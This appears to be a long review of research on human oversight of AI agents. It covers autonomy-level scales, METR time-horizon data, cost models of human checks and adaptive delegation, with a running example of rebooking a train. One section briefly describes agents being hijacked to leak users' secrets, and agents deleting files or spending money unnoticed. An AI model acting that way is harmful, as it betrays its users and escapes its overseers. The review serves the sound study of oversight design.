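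*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) makes a related philosophical argument. People can leave much unsaid when they delegate to a colleague, who picks up their reasons through conversation and a shared upbringing. For an agent, someone has to write those reasons down beforehand, in a form that the agent can follow and the person can later inspect. The paper draws on Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, which describes how people move from operating a process to supervising a machine that runs it, but argues that the theory applies only imperfectly to agents.

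The contrast between tasks and intentions is useful but overstated. The planners that Klein and colleagues criticised in 2004 already started from goals. Language models add the ability to accept a goal stated in ordinary words, on almost any subject, without a designer defining it first.

Simões-Marques's remedy also comes from the older research. Ecological interface design, which Vicente and Rasmussen set out in 1992, shows operators of systems such as nuclear plants the constraints they work under. Simões-Marques proposes that an agent display its work at four levels, from the user's purpose down to the data. On the Friday task, the screen would show the aim of a free Friday, the plan to settle the client's meeting before buying a ticket, the calendar and travel tools, and the individual changes. The agent would also ask the user to approve its interpretation of the goals before acting.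 The design is plausible, but he hasn't tested it with users, so his paper gives no evidence that it closes either gap.

### The reply from design principles

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) answer this objection in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*. They acknowledge that many of the studies behind their principles used scripted or narrow agents, but argue that the principles describe the relationship between a person and an agent, regardless of the agent's technology. If simple agents already had to set accurate expectations, negotiate control and help repair failures, the need is even more urgent for more capable ones.

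*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives a reason from human factors called the "irony of automation", in which people find it harder to step in reliably as a system becomes more capable. Automation handles the routine cases, so people get little practice for the rare ones where their judgement matters most.

Zhu and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, drew their 14 principles from 106 papers published since 2019. Many of the papers report experiments, which gives several principles empirical support, but only eight concern teamwork. The team searched one database for titles containing "human-agent" or both "agent" and "design", which would miss much of the teaming research. The principles therefore overlap with the older frameworks but do not test them.

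To try the principles out, three of the researchers each rated nine current products from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed). ChatGPT averaged +1.14 and Claude Code, a coding agent, +0.43, while Character.ai, a companionship service, averaged −0.36. The products scored lowest on behaviour over time, especially on preventing unhealthy dependency (−1.22). The exercise shows that people can use the principles to find faults in language-model products, though these raters had helped write the principles. It doesn't show that products that follow the principles work better for their users.

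The argument that capability makes the principles more urgent is fairly good as far as users' needs go. A user who hands over an inbox needs a way to correct the agent at least as much as someone who hands over a list of targets. But this doesn't show that the older ways of meeting that need still work. Zhu and colleagues advise designers to put consistent behaviour ahead of accuracy, because users can adapt to systematic errors but not to random ones. A designer can give an agent a consistent layout and tone, but can't make it take the same steps twice when the variation comes from the model, or keep its behaviour the same after the provider replaces that model.

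## The view that agents should need people less

The first two views differ on which methods suit language-model agents, but both keep people closely involved. Supporters of the third view want builders to aim for agents that can work without previews, questions and approvals.

AI companies are working toward agents that need people less. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recalls that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in late 2025 that its model could work for more than 30 hours and build a complete workplace chat app without anyone stepping in. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Both companies sell agents, so they have a reason to advertise long unattended runs. Neither claim shows that a plan preview or an approval prompt wastes the user's time.

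### The cost of waiting for people

In *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) reject the "autonomy-first" mindset but set out the arguments for it. The most obvious is that waiting for people causes delay. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of test results from the nonprofit METR. If an agent finds a Thursday train within a minute and then waits two hours for its user to come out of a meeting and click "yes", nearly all of the time is spent waiting, and the cheap fare may have gone.

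Delay gets worse when one person runs several agents. Suppose each agent works for 20 minutes between questions, and the user needs 4 minutes to answer each question properly. The user can then answer six questions in each 24-minute cycle, so a seventh agent would have to wait, and the user would have no time for other work. If the agents worked for two hours between questions, the same user could keep 31 busy. The user could also speed up by approving requests without reading them, but then the approval step would offer no protection.

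People cost money and may need training. Agents can work around the clock, and a company can add more of them without hiring more staff. Human feedback can also be biased, inconsistent or wrong, in which case an agent that follows it does worse. Supporters of autonomy therefore suggest that agents learn from structured data or by practising on their own.

NASA researchers described a pattern in which developers add a person to monitor brittle automation. This gives some support to the view that agents should need people less. If brittleness is the only reason for having the person there, automation that stops being brittle no longer needs that person.

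### How long a task agents can finish

METR provides the best-known evidence that agents need less help. It estimates how long each task in a test suite takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it, and runs each agent six times on every task. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. In its simplest form the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

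where t is the time a skilled person needs, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent succeeds half the time when t = h, so METR calls h the 50% time horizon. It measures how hard a task the agent can do, and not how long the agent runs, so nobody can compare it directly with Anthropic's 30 hours.

METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little basis for setting an upper limit. In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it was using. Only 31 of that suite's 228 tasks took eight hours or longer (METR, 2026).

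On 20 November 2026, METR published its latest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is well above 16 hours, but the May warning applied to the older set of tasks. The uncertainty range around the Opus 4.6 estimate is still a reason to treat "about a week" as rough.

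Errors in the estimated lengths of tasks are another reason for caution. METR (2026) estimated that correcting them might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out any cut from zero to 60%. A 30% cut would turn 16 hours into about 11. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If anything, this makes the recent gains, all above 30 minutes, more impressive.

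However, a 50% chance of success is far too low for work that nobody checks. If β is 1 (chosen here for easy arithmetic), an agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of 4 hours at 80% and about 10 minutes at 99%. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, but it doesn't measure them at 99% because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

The tasks are also mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model reads a screen and operates a computer, partly because the models had poor vision. At those ratios, a 16-hour horizon would shrink to about 10 to 24 minutes, although newer models may have narrowed the gap. An agent that clicks through a travel site is doing this kind of work.

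Real jobs are messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and mostly have answers that a program can check. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes other differences that METR listed, including that the tasks involve no other agents and that mistakes carry a penalty in very few of them. Rebooking a train around a client's meeting, by contrast, involves other people, and a mistake with a non-refundable ticket costs money.

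The November update tried to test some of this by having models design new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI, a research institute, tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google and argues that the gap between tests and real work is widening. These results don't refute the view that agents will need people less, since newer models will replace all of these. But they suggest that agents will stop needing people for checkable work, such as fixing a program that fails its tests, well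 before they stop needing them for work that depends on judgement.

### Zou and colleagues' reply

Zou and colleagues answer the autonomy-first arguments with a formula for the usefulness, U, of an agent system:

U = V × S − C_h − C_e

V is the value of a completed task, S the rate of success, C_h the cost of involving people, and C_e the cost of errors, including damage to reputation and to society. The right amount of human involvement maximizes U. An agent that never consults anyone has almost no C_h, but its C_e may be higher as a result.

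The formula comes without numbers, so the ones in this example are invented. Rebooking the train is worth $40 to the user, a failed attempt costs $60, and checking the agent's choice takes $3 worth of the user's time.

| Agent | Success rate | V × S | C_h | C_e | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, alone | 90% | $36.00 | $0 | $6.00 | $30.00 |
| Weaker, with a check | 97% | $38.80 | $3 | $1.80 | $34.00 |
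| Stronger, alone | 98% | $39.20 | $0 | $1.20 | $38.00 |
| Stronger, with a check | 99% | $39.60 | $3 | $0.60 | $36.00 |

The check is worth its cost only with the weaker agent. Zou and colleagues accept this and say repeatedly that the best level of human involvement will fall as AI improves. They therefore disagree with the autonomy-first camp mainly about timing. They think people should stay involved for now because current agents invent facts, misread vague instructions and leave it unclear who is legally responsible. They would let agents do many subtasks alone and bring people in only at critical decisions, which is close to what a sensible supporter of autonomy would want.

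The weakness of their reply is that it doesn't estimate any term in the formula. They also made their case in 2025, about weaker models. Experiments have to test whether a person and an agent together do better than the agent alone, and the formula shows what those experiments need to count. Zou and colleagues complain that most evaluations measure the agent's accuracy and ignore the time and effort of the people who help it, which makes systems with a person in them look better than they are.

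The example also leaves out rare disasters. Suppose that in one job in a thousand the stronger agent, working alone, sends a message that loses the user a $5,000 contract, and that a check would catch it. This adds $5 to the average cost of errors, so the agent alone is now worth $33 and the checked agent, at $36, is the better choice again. A builder who wants to drop the check has to show that such errors are rarer than that. The builder would need about 3,000 runs without a disaster to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand. A complete METR evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and isn't designed to look for disasters.

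### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at Hugging Face go further than Zou and colleagues. They argue that the more control a user gives up to an agent, the more risks to people arise. To reach this conclusion, they collected descriptions of agents from research, marketing and news, sorted the claimed benefits and harms under 14 values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency, and asked how each changes as agents become more autonomous. They found that autonomy brings both benefits and risks for some values, such as efficiency, but that the risk rises for safety, security and privacy.

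On safety, they argue that steps which look harmless one by one can combine into something harmful. An agent that operates a computer as a person does can delete files or spend money without setting off any alarm, because its actions look like the user's. Security gets worse once an agent can write and run its own code. Until then, a developer controls which code the agent can use and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may open a breach that nobody foresaw. Outsiders can also hijack an agent and have it leak its user's secrets.

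"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" concludes that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms. The paper categorizes possible harms but doesn't measure how often they happen or how much people would gain in return. It also defines full autonomy inconsistently. In the text, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", but in the list of levels, any model that creates and runs new code qualifies. Under the second definition, the paper's objection would extend to an ordinary coding agent confined to a test machine. The first definition excludes that agent and is much easier to defend. Neither definition covers an assistant that can use only a fixed set of mail, calendar and travel tools.

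"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" cites a false alarm from 1980 as a warning. Computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake. The example shows that a person can be worth having even if they are almost never needed, and that the person needs independent information. An approval prompt doesn't provide this if it describes an action only in the agent's own words.

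Mitchell and colleagues, unlike Zou and colleagues, see a lasting need for people. They argue that people should keep some control even over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Supporters of full autonomy reply that such a system could make up for human error and irrationality and help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that developers could build it without giving it full autonomy.

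### What better models could change

When people are involved to catch a model's mistakes, better models can remove the need for them. But an agent will still need the user when the user knows something it can't find out. For example, an agent can't learn from a calendar whether the user wants to keep Friday's lunch. A better model may guess correctly more often and may know which gaps are worth asking about, so users should expect fewer questions, but still some. Being good at hard problems also doesn't guarantee that a model understands what users want. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a commentary on an OpenAI model from November 2026, Zvi finds that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. That is one reviewer's impression, though he says most of the feedback was negative.

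It is harder to settle whether better models reduce the need for people to guard against rare serious errors, because greater capability can both lower and raise the risk. If a new model makes a tenth as many serious errors per action, but people trust it with twenty times as many unattended actions, the number of serious errors doubles. A more capable agent can also do more damage when someone hijacks it. People who are out of practice offer less protection, and the errors that remain are the unusual ones. Improvements in the model could still outweigh these risks in a narrow job with a long record of safe runs, such as rebooking trains within a price limit.

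Making agents more capable doesn't settle who is responsible for what they do. Zou and colleagues note that agents are not accountable under existing law, and that a person who supervises one can often be named as responsible. If that person has approved 200 actions in a day without reading them, they are responsible in name only. Governments could instead hold the company that built or deployed the agent responsible, and then the user's approval would matter less. Until someone settles this, firms may hold back on using agents for reasons unrelated to test scores. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, makes that prediction about American companies after METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview.

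The argument from delay and cost is strongest against approval requests for actions the user could easily undo, such as moving a calendar entry. It is much weaker against a stop button, a spending limit or a log of what the agent did, because these take almost none of the user's time until something goes wrong.

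## Do levels of autonomy help in designing agents?

If an agent needs a person for only some actions, its builder has to decide how much it does alone. Since the 1970s, human factors researchers have described that choice with levels of autonomy, which are steps on a scale of how much a machine decides or does without a person. Researchers have proposed new scales for language-model agents, although the older ones had already drawn serious criticism.

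### From ten levels to four stages

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew up the best-known scale while reviewing how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. In the version that later researchers usually quote, the levels are roughly these:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
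2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time.
7. It acts, then always tells the person.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it chooses to.
10. It decides and does everything, and ignores the person.

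The scale combines three things that a designer could vary separately. Levels 2 to 4 concern who narrows the options, levels 5 and 6 concern permission, and levels 7 to 9 concern reporting. An agent that asks permission to buy a ticket but never reports whether the purchase went through does not clearly fit any level.

The scale also leaves out how the computer came to understand the situation. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split the work into four stages, each of which can be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. They argued that automation changes what people do as well as taking work away from them. So the designer picks a provisional degree for each stage and estimates the effect on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency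 and skills. The designer then adjusts the design based on how reliable the automation is, how much harm a wrong decision would do and how easily the parts fit together.

Here is one possible design for the agent that has to clear a user's Friday and rebook a train:

| Stage | What the agent does | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reads the calendar, recent mail and the timetable without asking | High |
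| Analysis | Works out alone which meetings can move and which trains fit | High |
| Decision | Offers three trains and lets the user choose | Low |
| Action | Moves the meetings and buys the chosen ticket without asking again | High |

On the ten-level scale, this agent is at level 3 when it offers trains and at level 7 when it moves meetings and reports afterwards. A designer can't tell from either level that the user takes no part in the analysis. Suppose the client wrote "Friday is tricky, let me see", and the agent took this as agreement to move the meeting. All three trains may then leave before a meeting that the client still expects to attend, and the user would choose between them without any warning. With the table, a designer can find that gap and have the agent list its assumptions beside the trains.

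Even with four stages, the table's last row groups reversible calendar changes with the purchase of the non-refundable ticket. The designer needs a separate row for each kind of action, which makes the table close to a plain list of permissions.

### Critics and defenders of levels

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended dropping levels altogether in *The Role of Autonomy in Department of Defense (DoD) Systems* (2012). It argued that levels draw attention to the computer instead of its collaboration with the operator. Levels also suggest that a vehicle can run at one level for a whole mission, but in practice an operator may leave navigation to the machine while personally deciding what counts as a target.

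In briefing slides, the Defense Science Board told the Department of Defense to "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy". It wanted designers to work out instead which thinking tasks to give the person and which to give the computer, how autonomy supports a particular capability, and what the trade-offs are. The Board defines autonomy as a capability that makes "a particular action" automatic, or self-governing within boundaries, and *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) repeats the definition. Under this definition, it makes more sense to ask about the Friday agent's autonomy in buying tickets than about its autonomy overall.

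The task force's work prompted Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) to attack the whole idea of levels of autonomy in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. The first myth they describe is that autonomy has a single dimension. They distinguish self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. An agent that can choose a ticket but has no authority to spend money may ask needless questions, while a much weaker program with full use of the user's account may make expensive mistakes. The other myths, as listed by the University of Colorado, include the ideas that levels are clearly separated, that autonomy is a "widget", and that full autonomy removes the need for people to collaborate with the machine.

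The experimental case for levels comes from Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. Designers had usually given a task either to the person or to the machine. The argument for intermediate levels was that they could keep operators involved, aware of what was happening and able to take over. Endsley and Kaber had 30 people run a simulated control task at various levels, with occasional automation failures. Under normal conditions, performance improved most when the machine carried out the actions, but after a failure, people recovered worse if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. Results were worse when the person and machine generated options together than when either did it alone.

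Designers can use these findings, but they concern which function the machine takes over more than how high it ranks on a scale of autonomy. Kaber has since expressed doubts about models based on levels. Jamieson and Skraaning report in a published reply that he accepts that the models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. He also wants researchers to leave artificial settings and study the problems that designers of real systems face. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with much of this. Levels remain useful to experimenters, who need something definite to vary, but that does not mean designers should choose one.

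### New scales for language-model agents

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind included a scale of autonomy in their 2024 paper on levels of artificial general intelligence. Its six levels are no AI, and AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and an agent. In their account, the higher levels become possible as models become more capable.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, reject that link. They define autonomy as the extent to which someone has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. A builder can therefore change it while keeping the same model, tools and environment. Their five levels describe the user's role. On the Friday task, the same agent could work in any of these ways:

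1. **Operator.** The user plans the day and does most of the work. The agent drafts a message or lists trains when asked.
2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The user phones the client while the agent moves the other meetings, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent does most of the planning and the work. It asks whether to keep the lunch, and whether Thursday or Saturday suits the user better. The user can pause it or send it changes but can't take over.
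4. **Approver.** The agent chooses the Thursday train itself and asks only for permission to buy the ticket, or for a password it lacks.
5. **Observer.** The agent does everything. The user can read a log and press an emergency off switch.

The distinction between consultant and approver is the most useful part of this scale for a designer. Both agents stop once to ask about the train, but a user who would prefer Saturday is more likely to mention it when asked to choose a day than when asked to approve a Thursday ticket. Feng and colleagues' scale therefore gives the designer a reason to consider what the agent asks as well as how often.

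A single level still leaves out much of how an agent behaves. A sensible Friday agent would treat its user as an observer when it reads the calendar, a consultant about the lunch and an approver for the ticket. If the builder calls this a level 4 agent, the user can't tell whether it will also move meetings without asking. Feng and colleagues let level 4 users choose which actions need approval, so the same product may behave quite differently for two people.

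Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt their six levels of autonomy from the car industry's scale for self-driving. They argue that autonomy alone doesn't describe an agent well enough to govern it, so they add scales for efficacy (how much the agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. They rate efficacy by combining the agent's degree of control with the type of environment, which can be simulated, "mediated" (where the agent can affect the world only through people) or physical. Limited control of a physical environment scores 3 out of 5, the same as intermediate control of a mediated one.

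The Friday agent fits neither of the last two kinds, because it buys a ticket with no person in between but handles no physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own example of an AI that executes trades worth millions fits neither kind for the same reason. They call the grid a heuristic and suggest that reversibility could be another dimension, which would help more with the Friday task than the distinction between physical and mediated environments. The driving scale also suits general assistants poorly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's fourth level, like the car industry's, lets a system act alone in certain circumstances, and engineers can specify those circumstances much more easily for a car than for an open-ended agent.

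*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a review procedure at ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate what a system can do, from C1, which returns results when called, to C5, which could run an entire operation. This rating sets the highest level of permission they may consider, on a scale from A1 to A5. At A1 the system works only when a person calls it, at A2 it only gives advice, and at A3 it acts under supervision. If the risk at the highest permitted level is unacceptable, reviewers try the next one down, and if it is too high even at A1, the system goes back for redesign.

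ExxonMobil has deployed two systems at autonomy levels below their capability ratings. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Its reviewers rated its capability C4 but allowed it only A3 autonomy, because unsupervised repairs could corrupt data that other systems use. The other helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3 but only gives advice, because installing wrongly sized equipment in a well can't be undone. These deployments show that people can apply the procedure. Zheng and colleagues think they also demonstrate its effectiveness, but the paper doesn't compare results with and without it.

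The procedure also lets an agent qualify for A3 if a person approves its actions, if people can reverse them, or if other safeguards limit the damage. So an agent that asks before every message and one that freely moves calendar entries could have the same level. A cap based on capability also makes little sense for simple systems. A spam filter is roughly a C1 system, yet it sorts mail all day without anyone calling it, which A1 would forbid. Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may get more freedom within a narrow scope, but their table of maximum levels doesn't allow for it.

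| Scale | What it grades | Who uses it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role, in six steps linked to capability | Proposed for people tracking progress towards general AI | Which parts of a task the person keeps |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role, in five steps | Proposed for developers and certifying bodies | How harmful or reversible each action is |
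| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Freedom from outside control, next to efficacy, goal complexity and generality | Proposed for policymakers and developers | What the agent should ask its user |
| Zheng and colleagues | Capability and permission, in five steps each | ExxonMobil's reviewers | Differences between actions at the same level |

The same level number means different things on different scales. At level 3, Morris and colleagues treat the AI as a collaborator, while Feng and colleagues treat the user as a consultant. On the ten-level scale, level 3 means that the computer offers a short list of options. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no widely accepted definition of "agent" and treat autonomy as only one of its five dimensions. They also cite a study in which users misjudged when they had to take over, and hesitated to give instructions because they didn't know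 how far the agent would go. A clear label could help such users if builders agreed on what it meant.

### Scoring autonomy from code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, score an agent by reading the code that runs it, without starting the agent. They tried this on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework, and rated each one lower, middle or higher on five attributes:

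- Actions: whether the agent can only converse, use preset tools or run any code.
- Environment: how far the developer has walled it off from the machine it runs on and from the internet.
- Orchestration: whether the exchanges between agents are fixed, flexible but limited, or unlimited.
- Human in the loop: whether it always consults the user, consults them only about when to stop, or never does.
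- Observability: whether people get dashboards or explanations, only logs, or nothing.

A reviewer can often determine an agent's autonomy score from one setting. AutoGen, for example, has a setting that controls whether an agent asks for human input always, only at termination, or never.

Three researchers scored ten applications, of which eight allowed arbitrary code and seven never consulted the user. The raters' overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.67 for orchestration and 0.65 for the human in the loop, but only 0.30 for actions, because developers can add their own tools or further frameworks that are harder to assess. This is a serious weakness because actions matter a great deal for judging harm.

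On the Friday task, a reviewer could see from the code that buying a ticket requires approval but might miss that the calendar tool emails every guest whenever a meeting moves. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that the method also can't determine whether an agent that asks after each mouse click is less autonomous than one that asks only after trying several searches.

Their most practical finding is that application developers mostly kept the framework's default settings, including those for human oversight. But one project, Composio, consistently overrode the default that runs code inside a protective container. So the people who choose a framework's defaults probably affect more agents than anyone who publishes a scale of autonomy levels.

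### Measuring how much help an agent needs

Feng and colleagues propose a different test, called an assisted evaluation. A standby user, either a person or another AI, helps the agent with a set of tasks, and the evaluators increase the help round by round until the agent reaches a pass mark. They then use a log of the user's involvement to assign the agent a level of autonomy.

Suppose a developer tests a scheduling agent this way and sets the pass mark at 80%. These figures are invented:

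| Round | User's involvement | Tasks completed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 62% | Fails as an observer-level agent |
| 2 | Approves or rejects actions | 71% | Fails as an approver-level agent |
| 3 | Also gives preferences and advice | 84% | Passes as a consultant-level agent |

The agent needs at least consultation to pass, so it gets level 3. If testing started with no help, placing an agent at level 1 would take five rounds. The developer could save effort by testing this agent at level 3 first. After it passed, the developer would test it with approvals only and stop when it failed.

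The agent's level depends heavily on the pass mark. At 70% it would be at the approver level, and at 60% at the observer level. Feng and colleagues don't recommend a figure. A pass mark of 80% would be far too low for buying non-refundable tickets.

Small tests make the score noisy. If the agent completes 84% of 175 tasks, the margin of error is about 5 points either way, so its true rate could be below 80%. Reducing the margin to 4 points would take about 320 tasks. Feng and colleagues describe three existing test suites, with 369, 175 and 120 tasks, so only the first is large enough. The score also depends on who helps the agent, since a user who knows the job gives better advice.

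A more basic problem is that the test measures how much help the agent needs to succeed, but not whether it asks for help. In the first round, the agent failed 38% of the tasks. It may have stopped each time and explained what was missing, or it may have bought the wrong ticket each time. Its score would be the same in both cases, but it would be safe to leave unsupervised only if it had stopped.

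This also fits poorly with the claim that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. A builder might set a very capable agent to ask before each purchase. If the agent waits for an answer that never comes, it fails the first round. But if the request expires and the agent carries on, as AutoGen's settings can allow, it may pass without help and count as an observer-level agent, even though its users would still get approval requests every day.

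Feng and colleagues propose using levels in autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. The developer would give the certifier, which could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The certifier would then run its own private tests. Other developers could read the certificate before connecting their agents to this one. This could help them avoid, for example, a group in which every agent needs an operator and all of them wait for instructions.

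The assisted evaluation is weak evidence for such a certificate, because it measures the least help an agent needs to succeed, while a certificate limits how much the agent does alone. A certifier would have to test whether the agent still consults its user when it could finish without help. The certificate would also lapse whenever the model, tools or environment changed, and if the model changed without notice, neither the developer nor the user would know the certificate had lapsed.

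An agent's certified autonomy level doesn't measure its risk. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money alone with a level 4 agent that needs a person's approval first. They argue that the two pose similar risks if the person can approve with one click.

### Which criticisms still apply

Some of the newer scales answer the objection that autonomy has more than one dimension. At ExxonMobil, Zheng and colleagues separate capability from permission, much as Bradshaw and colleagues, whom they don't cite, separate self-sufficiency from self-directedness. Under the newer frameworks, more autonomy isn't always better. Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for work where mistakes have serious consequences, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel oppose full autonomy unless an agent's effects are contained and its capabilities are limited and reliably aligned. Feng and colleagues also grade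 the user's role, which partly answers the Defense Science Board's complaint that levels draw attention to the computer.

However, the newer scales still tend to give one level to a whole agent. The Board had objected to this for vehicles on a single mission, and it suits agents even less, because the same agent may sort photographs and cancel a contract. The boundaries between levels are also still unclear. Feng and colleagues write that a level 4 agent contacts its user only about missing credentials, consequential actions and problems it can't resolve. Yet in their example, the level 4 agent stops to confirm that the user wants a casual report in bullet points.

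Researchers could test whether a scale helps by comparing agents designed with and without one. They would give several teams of designers the same model, tools and brief, such as building an agent to manage calendars and travel. Some teams would use Feng and colleagues' five roles. Others would use a plain list that records whether each action needs approval and whether anyone can undo it, and the rest would get neither. Untrained users would then work with the finished agents on tasks that contain planted mistakes, and the researchers would count the harmful errors that got through, the tasks completed and the minutes of attention each user spent.

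The comparison with the plain list is the important one, because almost any checklist might make designers more careful. The scale would be worth using if, for the same amount of the user's attention, agents designed with it let through fewer harmful errors than agents designed with the list. Independent reviewers would also have to give the same agent the same level. Cihon and colleagues measured this agreement for their scores, and Zheng and colleagues plan to study how consistently reviewers assign theirs.

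## Can a person and an agent share out the work?

Deciding how much an agent does alone doesn't determine which parts of a task it does or who chooses them. On the Friday task, the agent is probably better at comparing forty trains and the user better at phoning a touchy client, and either could write to colleagues. Human factors researchers have studied how to divide work between people and machines since the 1950s. Their approaches differ mainly in who may change the division and when.

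### Fixed, adaptive and adaptable splits

The oldest answer is to list what people and machines each do better, and it goes back to a 1951 report by Fitts and colleagues on air navigation and traffic control. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) recount that later researchers also considered teamwork, job design and the organisation around the task. Which party is better suited to a task can change during the work, so a fixed list can go out of date. For example, the user may be the right one to phone a client, but not if the call has to be made while they are in a meeting.

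In adaptive automation, the machine changes the division of work while the work goes on, for example by taking over a task when the operator seems overloaded, whereas in adaptable automation the person changes it. The Electric Elves assistants were largely adaptive, since they chose when to hand a decision to their users. Adaptive automation spares people from reassigning work, but they can lose track of who is doing what. Adaptable automation avoids this problem, but the person has to notice that the division needs changing, possibly when they are busiest.

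Miller and Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, favoured the adaptable kind. They pointed out that people already solve this problem when they delegate, since a supervisor can give a subordinate detailed orders or only a rough aim. They also redefined a level of automation as a pattern of roles and permissions set for each task. This is close to what the Friday agent needed, which was a row for each kind of action.

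### Calling a play

Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, describes a prototype that applies this idea to unmanned combat aircraft. The operator calls plays from a "playbook", as in the Air Force's IMPACT system, and the machine fills in the details. To call the play "Airfield Denial", an operator goes through these steps:

1. The operator picks Airfield Denial from the three missions in the system.
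2. The system looks the play up in a task model, a description of missions and their parts that operator and machine share. This play has a flight in, an attack and a flight out, and sometimes an attack on air defences as well.
3. The operator supplies a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, usually by clicking on a map.
4. The operator chooses the aircraft or leaves the choice to the machine.
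5. If the operator wants more control, they open one part of the play and add requirements. The flight in, for example, can be in formation or dispersed.
6. The operator presses "Finish Plan". An automated planner fills in whatever is still open, or reports that no plan fits, for instance because the target is too far away for the aircraft's fuel.

An operator can produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, or specify the mission almost down to individual manoeuvres, so the division of work varies each time. However, operators of the prototype could only name a plan and add things it had to include. They couldn't yet state just a goal, or forbid something such as flying through a particular valley. An agent's user usually starts with a goal and a prohibition, as in "clear my Friday, but leave lunch alone".

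In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple playbook in a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. They could call plays, steer the robots by hand from point to point, or do both.

In the first experiment, the playbook raised the success rate and shortened missions when the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence. In the second, participants did best when they could mix plays with manual control, although they reported slightly more workload. The third compared eight interfaces that differed in how flexibly people could give orders. Flexible interfaces performed better with four robots but had no advantage with eight. One likely reason is that choosing how to delegate takes effort, and people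 managing eight robots have little attention left for it. Someone who runs several language-model agents at once may face the same limit.

### Three newer ways to divide a task

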